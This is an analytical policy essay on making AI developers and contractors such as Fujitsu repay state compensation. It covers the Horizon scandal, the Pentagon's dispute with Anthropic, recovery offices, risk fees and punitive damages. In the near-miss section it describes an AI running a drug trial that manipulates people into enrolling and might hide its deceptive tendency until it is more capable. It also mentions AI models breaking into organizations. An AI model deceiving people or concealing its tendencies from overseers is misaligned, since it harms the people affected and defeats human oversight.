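Fujitsu accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute to compensation in January 2024. Two years later its European director, Paul Patterson, told members of Parliament that no minister had ever named a figure and that the company had set nothing aside in its accounts. The Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) records that he also refused to make an interim payment, citing the unfinished public inquiry and a police investigation. In March a minister told the House of Lords that whether to make an interim payment and how much to contribute in total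 "remains a decision for the company", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

The government depends on Fujitsu. The minister said the company provides communications with submarines and supports tax and border systems. It employs 5,000 people in Britain and was still running Horizon. Patterson said the government had chosen to give Fujitsu contract extensions worth about £500 million. When the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called the company a parasite, Patterson replied that it would walk away from the contracts if Parliament wished, but that this would harm the country.

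The government says it is waiting for the inquiry to finish. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers would seek binding commitments from Fujitsu. The government answered that the company's culpability would become clear only after the inquiry had published every volume of its report (Parallel Parliament, *Horizon IT System*, 2025). Ministers took the same position in July 2026 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*, 2026). Two days after that letter, the inquiry's chair wrote that he was still "some months away" from finishing. He has to warn everyone he plans to criticize and consider their replies (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). A Computer Weekly headline from November 11 suggested that an answer on Fujitsu's contribution would come "very soon" (listed in NewsNow, *Horizon Scandal News*).

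Fujitsu can fairly dispute the size of its share, since the Post Office prosecuted many of the workers itself and the government acknowledged in a joint statement that "many parties are involved" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). But this dispute is a weak reason to refuse an interim payment, which the government could credit against the final sum. Byrne told Computer Weekly that negotiations should start from an equal split. Half of £1.7 billion is £850 million, so at 4 percent interest each year of delay would be worth £34 million to the company.

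The government appears to have no statutory right to recover these payments. Byrne described a 2006 agreement that made Fujitsu liable for losses from system errors, and Lord Clarke, a former minister, urged the government to sue. But English contract claims usually expire six years after the breach, unless someone concealed the facts. The recourse clause proposed earlier would have given the state its own claim, with a deadline that ran from when it made the payments.

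Even with such a clause, the state has to sue a company that can pay. Patterson said that Fujitsu's British subsidiary made £15 million in its last financial year, while Byrne put the whole group's annual profit at at least £1.2 billion. A claim against the subsidiary alone might be worth little, so a guarantee from the parent company matters.

### Selective suits and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

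A government that can choose whether to sue can also single out a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a legitimate safety decision from a punishment.

Anthropic's contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Five days later Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove it within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

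Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

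Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a contractor is hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

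A recovery suit would give a disfavored developer more protection than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. The Pentagon made its decision first and defended it later in court, where judges asked whether the decision had enough support. Under pay-and-recover, the state would have to prove fault before it could collect anything, and a judge would have no reason to defer to a minister about whether an engineer skipped a test.

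But filing the claim can itself damage the developer, because lenders and customers may avoid a company that faces a $38 billion lawsuit, even if the company wins five years later. The developer would also struggle to prove that the government had singled it out. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who alleged racially selective prosecution to show that the government had not prosecuted similar people of other races. After the first AI catastrophe, the developer may have no similar company to use as a comparison.

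### Taking the decision away from ministers

The weakest remedy is a duty to sue or publish reasons, which the recourse clause already contains. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law unless Congress has given the agency standards to follow. Published reasons at least give legislators something to criticize. But whenever Parliament has asked British ministers why they haven't collected from Fujitsu, they have always given the same reason, that the inquiry is unfinished. A stronger rule would make the lawsuit the default and require a judge's permission to drop it.

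A state can sue a developer it depends on without destroying it, by accepting payment over twenty years if it wins. Some governments will say that they can't risk destroying an essential supplier, but that is a reason to collect slowly rather than to give up the claim.

An *independent recovery body* would separate the decision to sue from the departments that buy, test and promote AI. The liquidation of Bernard Madoff's investment firm is a partial model. After his fraud collapsed in 2008, an industry-funded protection body advanced limited sums to his customers, and a court-appointed trustee then recovered more than $14 billion. The trustee recovered most of that from people who had withdrawn money from the fraud, not from Madoff, but like an independent recovery body, the trustee had no contracts to protect with the people who had to pay.

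Independence is harder to guarantee inside the American government. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss the single director of an independent agency at will. A hostile president could use that power to start or stop a case.

*Court approval of settlements* guards against the state settling for too little. Since 1974, American courts have had to find that a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest before entering it as a judgment, and the public first gets 60 days to comment. But judges tend to defer to the government. In 2011 a federal judge refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that he had applied too strict a standard. An AI statute should require the judge to compare the settlement offer with the state's chance of winning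 and the amount the developer can pay.

The last option is *private enforcement for a share*. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. At 15 percent, someone who recovered $15 billion would receive $2.25 billion, far more than anyone needs to finance a lawsuit. Even 1 percent would be $150 million. Private enforcement helps when a government protects a favored company, but it doesn't protect a disfavored one and could expose it to more weak claims. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the False Claims Act's arrangement for private suits is unconstitutional, so an AI version would face a challenge.

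These remedies could replace the duty to publish reasons in the recourse clause:

> **Decision to sue.** (1) A Recovery Office brings the State's claim. Nobody who buys, tests or promotes AI systems for the State may direct it. (2) The Office must sue within two years of the Fund's first payment, unless a court agrees that the claim would probably fail or would cost more than it recovered. (3) A settlement takes effect only if a court finds it reasonable, given the strength of the claim and what the developer can pay. The Office must publish the terms. (4) If the Office misses its deadline without the court's agreement, the court may let a claimant with a plausible case sue in the State's name and keep up to 1 percent of the recovery. (5) The Office must publish its criteria for bringing claims and apply them to every developer.

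### What the developer expects to pay

Let *s* be the chance that the state sues after a catastrophe and *q₀* the chance that it then proves the fault of a developer that was at fault. As before, *R* is the $2 billion retention and *C* is the $15 billion the state can collect. After a catastrophe, a developer at fault can expect to pay:

*R + (s × q₀ × C)*

Now suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the $40 billion attack from 1 percent (*p₀*) to 0.2 percent (*p₁*). If a careful developer owes only its retention, the precaution reduces its expected payments each year by:

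*p₀(R + sq₀C) − p₁R*

| Enforcement | Expected payment after a catastrophe, if at fault | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | $2 billion | $16 million | No |
| 50% chance of suit, 40% chance of proof | $5 billion | $46 million | No |
| 50% chance of suit, 70% chance of proof | $7.25 billion | $68.5 million | Yes |
| Certain suit, 70% chance of proof | $12.5 billion | $121 million | Yes |

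The precaution saves society $320 million a year, so even the last case gives the developer well under half of the right incentive. That is enough to get the developer to take this precaution, but not an equally effective one that costs $150 million.

The developer will buy the $50 million precaution only if the chance of suit multiplied by the chance of proof is at least about 23 percent. In the second row, that product is only 20 percent. If private enforcement raised the chance of suit in that row from 50 to 80 percent, the precaution would save the developer $64 million, more than it costs.

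A settlement can also deter if it is large and certain enough. If the state always settled for $3 billion, the developer would again save only $46 million. To deter the developer, the settlement would have to be at least $3.4 billion.

Political favoritism weakens deterrence for the developers the state favors. Suppose the state always sues a developer it dislikes but has a 10 percent chance of suing one it favors, with a 70 percent chance of proving its case against either. Taking the precaution would save the disliked developer $121 million, so it does. It would save the favored developer only $26.5 million, so that developer doesn't take it and exposes the public to more risk.

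The graduated scale needs especially reliable enforcement because it makes a merely negligent developer pay at most $5.7 billion. If the state is certain to sue and has a 70 percent chance of proving its case, the precaution saves the developer about $56 million. If the chance of a suit is only 50 percent, the precaution saves $36 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. To make it worth buying, the state would then have to recover about 26 percent of its payments for ordinary negligence, instead of 15 percent.

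### Wrongful findings and hidden evidence

If *q₁* is, as before, the chance that a court wrongly finds a careful developer at fault, the yearly saving becomes:

*p₀(R + sq₀C) − p₁(R + sq₁C)*

With a 20 percent chance of a wrongful finding, the saving falls from $68.5 million to $65.5 million in the third row and from $121 million to $115 million in the fourth. The developer still buys the precaution in both cases. The effect is small because a precaution that prevents four-fifths of attacks also prevents four-fifths of the lawsuits in which a court could make this mistake.

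Court errors do more harm when the precaution is less effective. Suppose the precaution still costs $50 million but cuts the annual risk only to 0.6 percent, and so is worth $160 million to society. Under the third row's enforcement, it saves the developer $60.5 million if courts never blame a careful company. If courts blame a careful company 30 percent of the time, it saves only $47 million, which is less than its cost, so the developer doesn't buy it.

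Hiding evidence is a greater problem for the original precaution. Suppose deleting logs costs nothing and reduces the chance of proof from 70 to 40 percent, and the chance of a suit is 50 percent. A careful developer spends $50 million on the precaution and expects to pay $4 million in retention, a total of $54 million a year. A careless developer that deletes its logs expects to pay $50 million a year, so it saves $4 million by skipping the precaution and deleting the logs.

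If the state is certain to sue, the careless developer's expected cost rises to $80 million even with its logs deleted, and taking the precaution is again the better choice. An independent office that reliably sues can make up for some missing evidence. The presumption of fault for missing records would help by raising the chance of proof.

### Charging for the risk in advance

A developer that pays a yearly fee based on its risk has an incentive to reduce that risk even if nobody would ever sue. Under Trout's 2024 proposal for such fees, experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, they would also predict one another's answers, and the scheme would reward answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

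A fee equal to the expected value of the state's $38 billion payment would be $380 million a year without the precaution and $76 million with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $304 million in fees and $16 million in expected retention, for a total equal to the full $320 million benefit to society. Recourse can't match this incentive, because it never charges the developer for the $23 billion that nobody can collect, and it doesn't charge a careful developer for the risk that remains.

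Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers the objection that nobody knows the risk by arguing that insurers have priced unfamiliar catastrophes well when they knowingly covered them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. If officials underestimated the risk of an AI attack by the same factor of 50, they would set the fee at $7.6 million instead of $380 million.

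That comparison favors private insurers over a government fee. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, now recommends that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they don't, the government could require them to buy insurance and require insurers to offer it through a shared pool. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends that any such requirement focus on catastrophes and bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

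The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices that reward safer AI developers. Trout answers that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, make developers pay now for future losses and discourage excessive activity. That is true, but a premium based only on size would be the same with or without the precaution. The precaution would save the developer only the $16 million in retention, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

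The fee doesn't have to be exact, because the developer will buy the precaution if doing so reduces the fee by at least $34 million, about a ninth of the correct reduction. The larger danger is political, since a government reluctant to sue a favored developer may also be reluctant to charge it $380 million a year. But a low fee is at least visible before anyone is hurt.

Recourse is still useful alongside a fee, because it can reach a developer that pays the lower fee and then secretly removes the precaution.

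### Expected rescue

Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for a form of moral hazard in which a company has less to lose from a disaster because it expects a government bailout or subsidy. Without a backstop, customers and lenders might insist that a developer buy $10 billion of insurance, and the insurer might inspect the developer's safety work before agreeing. If they expect the state to pay for losses above $2 billion, customers and lenders have less reason to insist, and the inspection may not happen.

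The state's right to sue restores some of the demand for insurance, because the developer may want cover against the state's claim. That demand is weaker when the state is less likely to sue and win. A policy that pays the first $5 billion of the claim is worth $35 million a year to a careless developer if the state is certain to sue and has a 70 percent chance of proving fault. If the chance of a suit is 50 percent, the policy is worth half as much.

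Developers may expect a rescue even if the state refuses to create a backstop, so refusing would not solve the problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government provided subsidized insurance. A law passed in advance can at least set the retention, the fee and the repayment terms while the developer still wants something from the state.

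The state can pay victims without rescuing shareholders. If it needs the developer to stay in business, it can take shares as payment for its claim, so that the models keep running and the owners bear the loss. Investors who expect this have much more reason to ask about safety than investors who expect the government to forgive the debt.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

The state would sue after a catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay and, in the worst cases, the courts may not be working. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes making developers pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would award punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the harm.

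In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people against its developer's wishes. A more capable system might hide that tendency until it could do far more damage.

The size of the award depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. In the worked example, the developer can't pay $23 billion of the loss. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, an award of $230 million in each near miss would charge the developer for that amount. With ten, each award would have to be $2.3 billion, and with only one, $23 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says punitive damages work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

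With ten near misses per catastrophe, a developer without the precaution has about a 10 percent chance each year of owing $2.3 billion. If the precaution prevents near misses as effectively as it prevents catastrophes, it saves the developer another $184 million a year, which would make it worth buying even under the weakest enforcement in the table. If it stops only the largest attacks, the developer has as many near misses as before and doesn't save the $184 million.

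American courts may find the awards too large. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so a near miss that caused only $1 million of harm would rarely support more than about $9 million in punitive damages. Weil's supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

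A near miss that hurts nobody may not lead to a lawsuit. The UK AI Security Institute found no harm from the worst incident in its July 2026 test, so there was little for a victim to claim. A legislature could let the state seek a civil penalty in such cases, although the state might be as reluctant to seek one as to bring a recovery claim.

Large penalties would also discourage disclosure. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of the break-ins only because the company told them, and it might have hesitated if telling them had exposed it to a $230 million award. The law could reduce the penalty for a prompt report and raise it sharply for concealment. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring a regulator's approval before release, as for new drugs.
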